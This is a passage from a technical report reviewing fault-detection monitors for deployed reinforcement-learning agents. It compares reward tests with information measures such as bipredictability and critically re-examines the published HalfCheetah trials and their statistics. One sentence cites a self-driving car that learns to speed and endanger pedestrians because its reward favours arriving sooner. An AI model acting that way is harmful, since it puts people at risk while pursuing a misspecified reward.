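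The new tests detected every increase in control cost and every case of added action noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, the CUSUM and Hotelling's test detected few of these changes. The plain mean missed even a tripling of the control cost in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, the short window quickly detected a 30% increase in control cost, but detecting a 10% increase required the long window.

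For some changes in HalfCheetah, the three standard tests performed better on the first 100 steps of an episode than on one or even ten complete episodes. The two-step example shows why. The first reward alone falls by 1 standard deviation, but the plain sum of both rewards falls by only 0.2 standard deviations because the second reward is noisy.

Changes to the pole gave less consistent results. A shorter pole raised the average reward in Pendulum, but the test still raised an alarm because reward fell at the heavily weighted steps. With a longer pole, reward instead fell at some steps and rose slightly at the heavily weighted ones, and neither the uniform nor the partial test performed well. Only the mixed test gave at least reasonable results in every scenario. The weights make small changes easier to detect, but the weighted sum is not the quantity the agent was trained to maximise, so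 an operator who wants to know whether total reward has fallen still needs the unweighted mean.

The control-cost scenarios change only the reward formula, which also makes them unlike a broken machine. The robot, its sensors and its policy stay the same, so the distribution of the interaction stream does not change. The test's clearest successes therefore include detecting changes that involve no loss of coupling.

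Other researchers use change detection for agents that keep learning. Greenberg and Mannor note that a 2016 method by Banerjee and colleagues detects a change in the environment and then modifies the policy, but requires a known model of the transitions. *DARLING* (2026) attaches a detector to a learning agent and bounds the probability that the detector either raises a false alarm or detects a change more than a set number of steps after it occurs.

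### When nobody observes the reward

All these tests need a reward signal during deployment. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a robot that waters house plants. The owner has to be home to reward the robot for watering a dry plant, and a moisture sensor for every pot may cost too much.

A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward that the agent always receives. A monitored Markov decision process adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent receives the reward at each step but does not detect faults. A problem is solvable if one policy is best under every reward function that the agent's observations cannot rule out, and unsolvable otherwise. An unsolvable problem is hopeless if every policy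 is best under some possible reward function, as happens when the reward is never observable.

When a deployed agent receives no reward signal, a reward test has no data, and the interaction stream alone can't show whether the agent is achieving what its operator wants. The stream can still show whether the machine responds to commands as before.

If the reward is only sometimes missing, the designer has to decide how the learning algorithm should treat the missing values. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three options for a learning agent in a grid of 100 cells with eight plants, where the agent could request to observe its reward for a penalty of 0.2. When the algorithm counted missing rewards as zero, the agent learned to request observation at every step. When it discarded steps without a reward, the agent requested observation only while watering. When it used a learned model to estimate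 the missing rewards, the agent behaved nearly optimally without further requests.

The same options are available for a fault monitor, but their consequences differ. Counting missing rewards as zero would make the agent's performance appear to drop whenever the owner left the house. Discarding them would limit detection to times when the owner is home. A reward model could estimate the missing rewards, but Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that such models can extrapolate wrongly to situations in which the agent never receives a reward. A fault is likely to create unfamiliar situations, so the estimates may be least reliable when there is a fault to detect.

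A monitor can also use the reward the agent expects. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the total future reward for each available action. It groups states with similar Q-values and trains a classifier on episodes with known outcomes to predict safety violations. In three test problems, it predicted violations accurately about halfway through an episode, with few false alarms. However, Q-values reflect the conditions of training. After an actuator fails, an agent that is no longer learning still assigns each observation the same values as it would on a working machine.

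### When reward arrives late or is noisy

If the reward for an action arrives an hour later, a reward monitor cannot detect the action's effect before then. Monitoring episode returns also causes a delay, though a shorter one. A fault early in a HalfCheetah episode can go unreported for almost 50 seconds, and one that begins halfway through affects only half of that episode's return. Greenberg and Mannor's test reduces this delay by using rewards from incomplete episodes, but it still requires rewards to arrive step by step.

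When the result of a run arrives late, a monitor can sometimes use intermediate scores instead. *E-valuator* (2025) uses scores that a separate program, the verifier, gives to an agent's steps. It applies a sequential test to them during the run to judge whether the final output will be correct, and limits the rate of false alarms without assuming that the scores are independent. If the scores have the same distribution in successful and unsuccessful runs, no test of them can do better than guessing.

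Noise also slows detection. For a given fall in reward, doubling the standard deviation of the noise cuts the information per step to a quarter, which quadruples the delay under Lorden's formula. Covariance weights help only if the noise is larger at some steps than others or is correlated between steps.

### When the controller compensates

A controller that compensates for a fault can keep the reward close to normal, as the cart's integral controller did within a dozen steps. Monitoring reward had a detection rate of only 44.0% in the HalfCheetah trials of Hafez and colleagues.

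Compensating for a fault may still lower the reward if the reward includes a penalty for effort. Suppose a HalfCheetah agent runs at 5 metres per second with all six torques at a magnitude of 0.5. Its reward is 5 − 0.15 = 4.85 per step. After a fault, the agent needs torques of 0.55 to maintain the same speed, and the reward falls by less than 1%, to 4.82. A 21% increase in control cost would cause the same drop, and this increase lies between the two that Greenberg and Mannor detected with their short and long windows. A good reward test might therefore find the fault after several minutes of running. If the reward depended on speed alone, the fault would not change it.

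### When the reward comes from the failed sensor

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's framework assumes, as earlier theory did, that an observed reward is truthful, meaning the agent receives either the correct reward or none. A broken sensor can violate this assumption if the system also uses the sensor's readings to compute the reward.

Suppose, for example, that the reward for the cart with the offset position sensor is minus the square of the measured position. With an offset of 1, the average computed reward stays at −1.33, although the true mean squared position has risen to 2.33. Monitoring the reward therefore gives no more evidence of this fault than monitoring the rest of the stream.

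A sensor fault can also make performance appear to improve. If a running robot's speed sensor reads 20% too high, the computed reward rises, and a test for deterioration raises no alarm. Greenberg and Mannor note that a designer can modify their tests to detect changes in either direction, which would help here. A coupling monitor could also detect the fault, because the measured speed would no longer match the motion of the legs.

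Simulator trials seldom test this blind spot. A simulator normally computes the reward from the robot's true state, even when the experimenter corrupts the agent's observations. The reward is then based on information independent of those observations, which may not be available on a real robot.

### What only reward can detect

Reward measures what the operator wants more directly than any property of the stream does, and some deployed systems receive plenty of it. Behdin and colleagues call these cases measurable deployment. One of their examples, the code-completion system Cursor Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Suppose only 1% of those requests ended in a recorded acceptance or rejection, and users accepted 30% of the suggestions. If users' decisions were independent, a fall to 29% would be almost nine standard errors in one hour of data. A model of normal transitions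 would do little to help detect such a fall, though it might help explain it.

Reward can also change while the machine and its surroundings stay the same. This happens with the changing goals that Behdin and colleagues describe, and when energy prices rise and make the same motion less valuable.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, made the reward drift and left the rest of the recorded data unchanged. The scores of their transition detectors stayed byte-for-byte identical. A CUSUM that received the reward had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, for the weakest drift and 0.96 for the strongest.

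Mittag and colleagues point out that the scores must be identical because none of the transition detectors reads the reward. The check confirms that no reward data leaked into the detectors, but it does not measure their quality. It also shows that neither better training nor a lower threshold would help a reward-free monitor detect this change. The figure of 0.51 shows that access to reward does not guarantee detection.

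### Is a change without a loss of reward a fault?

Operators may not want an alarm about a change that doesn't hurt performance. Real machines wear continuously, and a sensitive monitor can detect very small changes. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, a CUSUM detects a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in a residual after about 30 seconds at HalfCheetah's 20 steps per second. If the robot runs as well as before, stopping it would be more disruptive than the change.

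One response is to tie the alarm to performance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does this for prediction models that adapt during use. Its method estimates a lower bound on the model's error without knowing the correct answers, and bases the alarm on that bound. The method limits the probability of a false alarm, but because its bounds are conservative, the alarm sometimes responds late to real degradation.

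The opposing argument is that reward reflects only the conditions the machine has met so far. The cart's integral controller, for example, hides an actuator offset by using part of the actuator's range to cancel it. If commands cannot exceed 2 in either direction, an offset of 1 leaves the controller only half its former strength against a large push from one side. An alarm before the push gives the operator time to repair the actuator.

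The reward formula may also omit something that matters. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that earns more reward for arriving sooner, and so learns to speed and endanger pedestrians. If its brakes weakened, the reward might not change until the car hit something, or even then if the formula ignored collisions.

Greenberg and Mannor consider it an advantage that the shorter pole was detected, even though it raised the average reward, because an early alarm can reveal a slight change before it grows and causes damage. Their experiments do not test this claim, since each scenario kept the change at a constant size. Testing it would require following machines after alarms that came without a loss of reward and counting how many later failed.

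## An information measure of coupling

Hafez and colleagues measure coupling with bipredictability, P, a number between 0 and 1/2. In their HalfCheetah trials, a monitor based on P and its components detected about twice as many faults as monitoring reward did. They also claim that P reveals an "informational cost of agency", which keeps P near one third in systems that choose actions. The definitions of entropy and mutual information are enough to check much of this claim. Derivations and worked examples in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

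### Definition and components

P is the information that the observation and action together share with the next observation, divided by the sum of the three separate entropies:

P = I(S,A; S') / C, where C = H(S) + H(A) + H(S').

Two further quantities describe what the variables do not share. Forward uncertainty, Hf = H(S'|S,A), is the uncertainty about the next observation given the current observation and action. Slippery ground or a noisy sensor would increase it. Backward uncertainty, Hb = H(S,A|S'), is the uncertainty about the current observation and action given the next observation. It is high when many actions lead to the same result, for example when a robot pushes against a wall with varying force and stays where it is. Hafez and colleagues call the difference ΔH = Hf − Hb the predictive asymmetry.

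The upper limit of 1/2 follows from the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either side:

I(S,A; S') ≤ H(S,A) ≤ H(S) + H(A)

I(S,A; S') ≤ H(S')

Adding the two lines gives 2·I(S,A; S') ≤ C, so P ≤ 1/2. This bound applies to any discrete variables, whatever the machine or task.

A dial with four positions illustrates how the quantities behave. Each position occurs equally often, so the position has an entropy of 2 bits. In most rows of the table, the dial advances one position per step, regardless of the commands. The last row describes a different system, whose outcome stores two independent random bits, S and A, so S' = (S,A).

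| System | H(S) | H(A) | H(S') | Shared information | P | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial advances by itself, no command recorded | 2 | none | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Same dial, each command repeats the position | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Same dial, random commands without effect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | −2 |
| Dial turns by the random number commanded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | −2 |
| Two independent bits, both stored in the outcome | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

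### Empowerment and transfer entropy

Two older measures focus on the effect of the action. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how much the past of one signal helps predict another signal beyond what that signal's own past predicts. For a single step from action to observation, it is I(A; S'|S). Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, is the largest value this quantity could reach in a given state across all the ways the agent could choose its actions. A parked car with a working engine has high empowerment, but the transfer entropy from its pedals is zero while nobody touches them. Researchers also use such quantities to train agents. *Generative Intrinsic Optimization* (2023), for example, describes a training method that maximises the information between an agent's actions and their future outcomes, given the current state.

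Hafez and colleagues object that empowerment measures influence in only one direction, while P covers the whole loop. The theory behind P is set out in a companion paper by Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, which splits the numerator into two parts:

I(S,A; S') = I(S; S') + I(A; S'|S).

The first part measures how well observations predict each other without knowledge of the action, and the second is the one-step transfer entropy. Adding them makes P broader but can hide a loss of control. Suppose the dial normally turns by the number commanded, and a cable comes loose so that it advances by one position per step instead. The transfer entropy falls from 2 bits to zero, but P, Hf, Hb and ΔH do not change, as the third and fourth rows of the table show for P and ΔH. The example shows that P does not measure control, although a real machine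 would rarely replace one perfectly predictable motion with another.

Transfer entropy, I(A; S'|S), has a different weakness. It is zero under a deterministic policy, even if every motor works, because the observation determines the action. For the cart with the controller u = −0.5x, it is zero both before and after the actuator's gain falls to 0.6. The numerator of P does respond, because successive positions become more alike when the cart returns to its target more slowly. Their correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and their mutual information rises from 0.21 to 0.49 bits. Hafez and colleagues use two-sided alarm limits, which allow for faults that strengthen the measured dependence, and they interpret a rise in P as rigidity.

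### Does an action variable lower the ceiling?

In the companion paper, Hafez and colleagues write that the limit of 1/2 still applies in principle when a system acts, but that an action variable makes it unattainable in practice. They explain that actions add degrees of freedom, which reduce predictability.

A sharper bound identifies the cost more exactly. The joint entropy H(S,A) equals H(S) + H(A) − I(S;A). Using this value in the first line of the earlier proof gives

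P ≤ 1/2 − I(S;A)/(2C).

Keeping the two uncertainties as well turns the bound into an equation:

P = 1/2 − [I(S;A) + Hf + Hb]/(2C).

P therefore falls below 1/2 only when the action repeats information already in the observation, the outcome is uncertain, or the outcome does not reveal what preceded it. The presence of an action does not by itself lower P, since the two independent bits in the table include an action variable and reach 1/2. They also meet two of the companion paper's three conditions for agency, because the observation does not determine the action and the action affects the outcome, but not the third, which requires ΔH to differ from zero.

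Conversely, a system with no freedom of choice can have a P of exactly 1/3. This happens when the policy is deterministic, the dynamics under that policy are deterministic and reversible, and the observation, action and next observation each have entropy h. The observation then determines the action and the next observation, so the shared information is h and C is 3h. The dial whose command repeats its position is an example, and it meets none of the three conditions for agency.

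The companion paper's statement is more accurate for a machine that runs continuously. The next observation of one step is the observation of the following step, so over a long steady run H(S') equals H(S). If both equal h, the shared information is at most h, and

P ≤ h / (2h + H(A)).

In a steady process, any variation in the action keeps P below 1/2. The two-bit example avoids this limit only because its outcome has more entropy than its observation, which a steady process cannot sustain. The limit depends on how much the recorded action varies compared with the observation, and it is 1/3 when the two have equal entropy. For a given amount of variation, the limit is the same for an agent that chooses freely, a controller that follows a fixed rule and a command that has no effect.

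### What the difference of uncertainties measures

In the HalfCheetah trials, ΔH averaged −0.56 bits in normal operation. Hafez and colleagues use its sign to locate the source of lost predictability, with a positive value pointing to the environment and a negative one to the agent. Writing out the two uncertainties shows why this is doubtful:

ΔH = [H(S,A,S') − H(S,A)] − [H(S,A,S') − H(S')] = H(S') − H(S,A).

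The joint entropy of all three variables cancels, so ΔH does not measure how the outcome depends on the observation and action. Shuffling the outcomes in a recording, so that each follows a randomly chosen observation-action pair, would leave ΔH unchanged.

In a steady run, where H(S') equals H(S), the expression simplifies further to −H(A|S). It then measures only how much uncertainty about the action remains once the observation is known. This makes two of the companion paper's conditions for agency, choice and asymmetry, the same. The simplification also explains why ΔH is almost zero for a system with no action variable, whether its dynamics are reversible or random.

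Hafez and colleagues also interpret the negative sign in opposite ways in the two papers. In the HalfCheetah paper, they take −0.56 to mean that forward uncertainty is larger, which contradicts their own definition. In the companion paper, they correctly take the negative sign to mean that backward uncertainty is larger. The error could matter in use because they propose that a future controller filter observations when forward uncertainty is larger and adjust actions when backward uncertainty is larger. Even a correct sign could not distinguish the cart's weak actuator from its changed dynamics, because the two produce identical streams.

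### Reported values for four kinds of system

The claim of a common value is based on four kinds of system. Trained HalfCheetah agents had an average P of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A simulated double pendulum, which has no action variable, had a P of about 0.48. Conversations between language models had a P of 0.275, with a standard deviation of 0.029. For image-recognition networks, Hafez and colleagues give no value of P. They cite a study that detected noisy inputs with 90% accuracy and no false positives, which shows that entropy measures respond to noise but is not evidence for a value near one third.

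Hafez and colleagues conclude from these results that systems which act on their observations settle near one third of the information budget, while systems without agency stay near one half. They attribute the difference to agency using up part of the budget, and think it does not depend on the kind of system.

Part of the difference comes from the formula, because the denominator has two entropies for the pendulum and three for HalfCheetah. The companion paper's first batch of pendulum simulations gave a P of 0.476 and a forward uncertainty of 0.173 bits, which together imply a state entropy of about 3.6 bits. If the recording also included a column of random numbers with the same entropy but no connection to the pendulum, P calculated from the true probabilities would fall to 0.32. That is close to the value for a running robot, even though the pendulum would still have no agency.

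### How 300 samples can produce one third

A monitor has to estimate the probabilities in the formula for P from data. For HalfCheetah, Hafez and colleagues standardised each reading and torque, sorted it into one of three equally wide bins, combined the bins by body part into symbols, and counted how often each symbol and combination of symbols occurred in a window of 300 steps.

Such counts underestimate entropy when there are many possible symbols. Seventeen readings with three bins each give 129 million possible patterns, and the six torques give 729. A running robot repeats its stride, so it uses only a small part of this range. Even so, an entropy estimated by counting 300 samples cannot exceed log₂(300), or 8.23 bits, which it reaches when no symbol occurs twice.

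If nearly every observation, action and outcome in the window is unique, so is every combination of them. All the estimated entropies, separate and joint, then approach 8.23 bits:

- **With an action variable:** the estimated shared information is 8.23 + 8.23 − 8.23 = 8.23 bits, C is 24.7 bits, and P is 1/3.
- **Without an action variable:** the estimated shared information is again 8.23 bits, C is 16.5 bits, and P is 1/2.

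These results give no information about the system. If S, A and S' were independent random numbers between one and a million, the true P would be practically zero, and most windows of 300 samples would give exactly 1/3. The bias persists with only ten equally likely values for each variable, where independent data would give an average estimate of about 0.18. With 300,000 samples of such data, the estimate would be close to zero.

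HalfCheetah's windows cannot have consisted entirely of unique symbols, because ΔH would then have been zero, but they may have come close. For example, estimated entropies of 7.67 bits each for the observation and next observation, 7.9 for the action and 8.23 for each joint entropy would give both reported values, a P of 0.33 and a ΔH of −0.56. Much lower entropies could also give these values, so the two averages alone are not enough to determine whether most symbols were unique.

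Hafez and colleagues found that four bins made the estimates unreliable at the available window sizes. Bins chosen to hold equal numbers of samples produced flat, uninformative measures. Such bins spread the data over more symbols, and if almost every symbol is unique, P stays near 1/3 whatever the robot does. Too few samples could therefore explain the flat measures, though other causes are possible.

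### The pendulum and the conversations

The pendulum's high value reflects real dependence between successive states, but any slow quantity sampled fast enough would produce something similar. Too few samples do not explain the value, because an entropy of 3.6 bits corresponds to about a dozen equally common states, far fewer than the 300 samples in a window. The researchers sampled the pendulum a thousand times per second and divided each of its four state variables into 16 bins. A window therefore covered 0.3 seconds, and the pendulum usually stayed in the same cell from one sample to the next. A pointer that crosses 12 cells at a steady speed and spends 25 samples in each gives a P of about 0.47 for the same reason.

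The companion paper compares two batches of 300 pendulum simulations, one with finer bins and longer windows than the other. The batches gave average values of 0.476 and 0.473, which is some evidence that the pendulum result does not depend on one particular setting. However, the table of results contains an error, since the average for the second batch is lower than its listed minimum.

*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) covers 4,574 turns in which a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions from three larger models. The observation S was the whole conversation so far, the action A was the small model's answer, and S' was the next question. Software divided the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and counted how often each token occurred.

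The researchers calculated joint entropy by merging the texts' tokens into one collection and computing its entropy. A true joint entropy depends on which values occur together, and merging discards this information. The resulting "mutual information" is closer to a measure of shared vocabulary.

P also depends heavily on the length of the conversation. After 200 turns, the conversations contained 58,000 to 94,000 tokens, so adding a 50-token question hardly changes the entropy of the collection. The estimated shared information is then almost the full entropy of the question, and P approaches H(S')/C whether or not the question follows from the answer. For example, entropies of 8.6 bits for the conversation, 6.0 for the answer and 5.5 for the next question would give a P of 0.27 and a ΔH of −3.1, close to the reported averages of 0.275 and −3.10.

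When the researchers inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks, P shifted significantly in all nine combinations of disruption and questioning model. A standard measure of sentence similarity and a language model acting as judge also detected all nine. Each test compared the average of five disrupted turns with that of the 30 turns before the first disruption, so it shows a difference after the fact and gives no rate of alarms per turn. P correlated significantly with sentence similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions and with the judge's scores in 15, which supports the researchers' view that P tracks the form of a conversation more than its quality. The results do not support a common scale for conversations and robots, because P is calculated differently for each.

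### The authors' reply and how to test it

Hafez and colleagues recognise that their choice of bins might affect the result, but give several reasons for confidence. One is that sorting data into coarse bins cannot increase mutual information. This is true when the probabilities are known, but an estimate from 300 samples can still be far too high, as it was for the independent random numbers. They also regard any estimated P above 1/2 as a sign of too little data. But the counts in a window form a valid probability distribution, so an estimate computed from them can never exceed 1/2, however few samples there are. An estimate within that limit is therefore not evidence of enough data.

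Hafez and colleagues also argue that if the same binning is applied to systems with and without agency, any bias affects both equally. But the bias in the example above is unequal, since it pulls P towards 1/3 with an action variable and towards 1/2 without one. The systems were also binned differently. HalfCheetah had three bins per variable, the pendulum had 16 and the conversations had merged token counts. They themselves describe each system as measured with "its own discretisation".

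Hafez and colleagues' strongest argument is that very different systems give similar results. This agreement cannot distinguish the proposed cost of agency from two simpler explanations, although it would normally count against an artefact of one method. The number of entropies in the denominator already separates the pendulum from the agents, and saturated estimates would produce the same separation. Hafez and colleagues leave a systematic test of bin counts and window lengths for future work.

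Several inexpensive tests on existing recordings would settle most of the question:

- **Shuffled data.** Within each window, pair every observation and action with a randomly chosen outcome. This removes the real dependence, so whatever remains of P is bias. The pointer's value would fall from 0.47 to about 0.05. If HalfCheetah's value stayed near 0.33, the published figure would reflect the sample size.
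- **More samples.** Each HalfCheetah run includes 14 fault-free episodes, or 14,000 steps, under a fixed policy. Computing P over all of them raises the limit on estimated entropy from 8.23 to 13.8 bits. A real property of the agent should remain as the sample grows.
- **Other bin counts.** P should be computed over a range of bin counts with enough samples for each. If it changes greatly, one third is a property of the chosen resolution.
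- **Other action columns.** Leaving the action out of HalfCheetah's calculation, or adding a meaningless one to the pendulum's, would show how much of the difference comes from the denominator.

Estimating the numerator without bins would provide a further check on it. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates mutual information in reinforcement-learning data from the distances between neighbouring samples. The denominator would still need bins, because without them the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative and the limit of 1/2 does not apply.

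*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* reports a test similar to shuffling for a different measure, an estimate of how much a message helps to determine the reply. Replacing a response with one from a different turn, while leaving the surrounding prompts unchanged, reduced this measure by 87% to 92%, which is good evidence that the measure depends on the actual response. The same test on P would show how much of the 0.275 depends on the actual response.

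A biased estimate of P can still serve as an alarm. The monitor compares each window with a baseline that has the same bias, so it can detect a fault that changes the estimate by more than its normal variation. The direction of the change is harder to interpret, because noise that spreads readings over more symbols weakens the true dependence but also makes repeated symbols rarer, which can push the estimate up towards 1/3. In the example with independent numbers, going from ten possible values to a million raised the estimate from 0.18 to 0.33, although the true dependence was zero in both cases.

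## The HalfCheetah trials: interaction stream against reward

Hafez and colleagues tested bipredictability as an alarm signal in 168 simulated HalfCheetah runs. Their monitor raised an alarm in 89.3% of the runs after they introduced a fault. The same alarm rule applied to reward raised an alarm in 44.0%. They report no test on separate fault-free runs, and chance alone could account for many of the alarms under their rule.

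### Agents and faults

The researchers trained 11 agents with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. They trained another 10 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The SAC agents reached returns of about 10,000 to 17,000 per episode, and the PPO agents reached about 6,000 to 8,000. With both groups, the researchers could check whether the monitor worked at different levels of performance. They froze each policy once its returns had stabilised.

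Each run lasted 50 episodes, or about 42 minutes of simulated time. The first 14 episodes had no faults and served as the baseline. One of eight perturbations began at episode 15 and continued to the end.

| Part of the loop | Perturbation | Levels tested |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Random noise on the actions | 1%, 3%, 4% |
| Sensors | Random noise on the observations | 1%, 3% |
| Surroundings | Force on the torso | 5 N, 10 N |
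| Surroundings | Stronger gravity | 110% of normal |

Hafez and colleagues tested each of 21 agents under eight perturbations, for a total of 168 trials. The faults are mild and include no dead motor, stuck actuator, delayed sensor or slow drift. The researchers do not say what the noise percentages are percentages of.

### The Information Digital Twin

A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a machine and usually tracks its physical state. The monitor in these trials, the Information Digital Twin, instead tracks the statistics of the interaction stream.

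Its first component calculates P, the forward uncertainty Hf, the backward uncertainty Hb and their difference ΔH from the three-bin symbols for each body part, over 300-step windows that advance 50 steps at a time. The second component raises an alarm as soon as any of the four quantities is more than three standard deviations from its baseline mean in even one window.

A third component would try to correct the problem by filtering the observations or damping the actions, without altering the policy. Hafez and colleagues specify where this component connects to the agent but not the rule for how strongly it acts, and they did not test it. In the companion paper, they compare the arrangement to the thalamus, a part of the brain that receives copies of sensory and motor signals. Such a component would make false alarms more harmful, because each one could interfere with a robot that was working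 properly.

For comparison, the researchers averaged the reward over the same windows and applied the same limits. The two monitors therefore had the same time resolution, but the reward monitor had one quantity that could trigger an alarm and the Information Digital Twin had four.

The windows also ran across the breaks between episodes. Hafez and colleagues report 991 windows per run, but there would be only 750 if each window stayed within a single episode. About three windows in ten therefore contain the start of an episode, when the robot accelerates from rest and earns less reward. These starts widen the normal range of the reward average, which could hide a small fall. They may also widen the range of the information measures, but the published figures do not show which signal is affected more.

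### Detection rates and latencies

In the following table, the numbers of trials are calculated from the published percentages.

| Signal | Detection rate | Trials out of 168 | Median latency (windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four quantities | 89.3% | 150 | 42 |
| P | 73.2% | 123 | 74 |
| Hf | 70.8% | 119 | 69 |
| Hb | 69.6% | 117 | 75 |
| ΔH | 69.0% | 116 | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 74 | 184 |

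On average, the Information Digital Twin raised an alarm in about seven of each agent's eight trials, and the reward monitor in three or four. The rates varied between agents, with standard deviations of 15.1 percentage points for the Information Digital Twin and 26.1 for reward. A paired t-test, which compares the two rates agent by agent, gave p < 10⁻⁶, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which agents the researchers trained. The test does not show how many of the alarms the faults caused.

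The window moves 50 steps at a time, so a median latency of 42 windows is about 2,100 steps, or 1 minute 45 seconds of the robot's time. The reward monitor's median of 184 windows is about 9,200 steps, or 7 minutes 40 seconds. Hafez and colleagues conclude from these medians that their monitor is 4.4 times faster.

The two median latencies cover different sets of faults. The companion paper explains that Hafez and colleagues recorded each missed fault as "NaN" (not a number), so it has no latency. Reward detected fewer than half of the faults, so its median over all 168 trials would fall among the missed ones and have no value. The reward median of 184 must therefore cover only the 74 trials in which reward raised an alarm, and the Information Digital Twin's median of 42 presumably covers only the 150 in which it did. Counting each miss as lasting until the end of the run would widen the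 gap. A direct comparison of speed would use only the trials in which both monitors detected the fault, and neither paper gives that comparison.

Neither paper breaks the detection rates down by perturbation. In the researchers' central example, moderate sensor noise moves P and Hf outside their normal ranges while the reward stays within its own, but they do not report how many of the 21 agents showed this pattern.

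### How often chance would raise an alarm

The baseline episodes set the alarm limits, so they cannot also serve as an independent test of false alarms. A rough calculation shows how common such alarms could be. If a score is normally distributed, 0.27% of windows fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. The 36 episodes after onset contain 36,000 steps, or 120 windows that do not overlap. If their scores are independent, the probability that at least one crosses the limits is

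1 − 0.9973¹²⁰ ≈ 0.28.

A monitor of one quantity would then raise an alarm in 28% of runs in which nothing had changed. The figure rises to 62% with three independent quantities and 73% with four. Three is the more natural number because ΔH is Hf minus Hb and adds no information beyond those two, though it can still cross its limits when neither of them does.

Several features of the experiment change these figures:

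- **Overlapping windows.** The monitor checked about 715 windows after onset, not 120. Successive windows share five sixths of their steps, so they are far from independent, but the extra checks still add opportunities for an alarm. If each score were a simple average of independent steps, the false-alarm rate for one quantity would rise from 28% to roughly 70% per run.
- **Estimated limits.** The 14 baseline episodes contain only about 46 windows that do not overlap. The estimated mean and standard deviation are therefore imprecise, which alone would raise the 28% to about 35%.
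- **Correlation between quantities.** All four quantities come from the same counts, so they tend to cross their limits together. This lowers the rate for the combined monitor. If they always crossed together, it would be no higher than for one quantity.
- **Correlation over time.** Slow changes in the robot's gait reduce the number of independent opportunities for an alarm. They also make it more likely that the baseline episodes are unrepresentative, which has the opposite effect.

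The reward results show that the simple model can be wrong. Reward raised an alarm in only 44.0% of the runs with a fault, so its false-alarm rate can hardly have been the calculated 70%. The information measures' true rates could also be well below the calculated ones, or above them if extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

The timing of the alarms supports Hafez and colleagues. If all the alarms were due to chance and equally likely at any time after onset, and 89.3% of runs had an alarm by the end, the median latency among those runs would be about 190 windows. The observed median was 42. For P alone, the median expected by chance is about 250 windows, and the observed median was 74. This concentration of alarms soon after onset suggests that the faults triggered many of them. It is not conclusive, because an agent whose limits were too narrow would also produce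 early alarms, with or without a fault.

The missing test would take an eighth of the original experiment's simulated time. The researchers could run each of the 21 agents for 50 episodes without a fault, set the limits on the first 14 and count alarms in the rest. Another HalfCheetah benchmark, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026), requires a successful run to have no false alarms, among other conditions.

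### Comparing one quantity with one quantity

P alone detected 123 faults and the reward monitor detected 74, a difference of 29 percentage points instead of 45. The ratio of their median latencies is 2.5 instead of 4.4. If both had a false-alarm rate of 28% per run, and chance alarms were independent of the faults, then without chance alarms P would have detected about 63% of the faults and the reward monitor about 23%. P would therefore keep a large advantage over this reward monitor if their false-alarm rates were equal, but the experiment does not establish that they were.

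The advantage of combining the four quantities is less certain. Hafez and colleagues take the increase from about 70% to 89.3% as evidence that the quantities detect different faults. P missed 45 faults, and at least one of the other three quantities raised an alarm in 27 of those trials. If each of the others had an independent 28% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would be expected in 21 to 28 of the 45 trials, depending on whether ΔH counts as a separate quantity. All of the improvement over P could therefore be due to chance.

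Wider limits would make the comparison fairer. If the limits for each of the four quantities were set at 3.4 standard deviations from its mean instead of 3, the combined monitor would cross them by chance no more often per window than a single quantity with limits at 3, assuming normal scores. The detection rate at the wider limits is unknown, but it could be computed from the existing recordings.

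The comparison also depends on the training algorithm. Hafez and colleagues measured how far each fault moved the average score, in standard deviations of the baseline. For SAC agents, the average shift was 0.93 to 1.02 standard deviations in the information measures and 0.60 in reward. For PPO agents, it was about 0.5 in both. The researchers suggest that changes in coupling are easier to detect in SAC agents because SAC encourages varied actions, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that single measures are not enough for PPO, where the Information Digital Twin's advantage comes from combining all four. The reported advantage for PPO agents, almost half of the total, therefore depends on a step that could produce a similar result by chance.

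When scores shift by one standard deviation, the average window is still well inside the three-standard-deviation limits. The monitor raises an alarm only when a window is unusually extreme, which is likely to happen at some point because each run has many windows. Page's cumulative sum is better suited to shifts of this size. If the windows did not overlap and their scores were independent and normal, it would need about 15 windows, or 4,500 steps, to detect the shift, with one false alarm per 10,000 windows. The three-deviation rule gives a false alarm about every 370 windows for each quantity.

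The mildest sensor fault may change the binned data very little. If the 1% noise level refers to each reading's standard deviation, and the bin boundaries lie one standard deviation on either side of the mean, the noise moves a reading into a different bin about 0.4% of the time. With 17 readings, about one step in 16 would then have at least one reading in a different bin. Any larger effect on the four quantities would have to come from a change in how the robot moves. Detection rates for each perturbation would show whether the monitor responds to such small faults.

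The reward monitor in these trials also used only a simple average with fixed limits. Greenberg and Mannor's weighted test detected HalfCheetah changes that a plain average missed, so it might close part of the gap.

### How many agents were in the analysis

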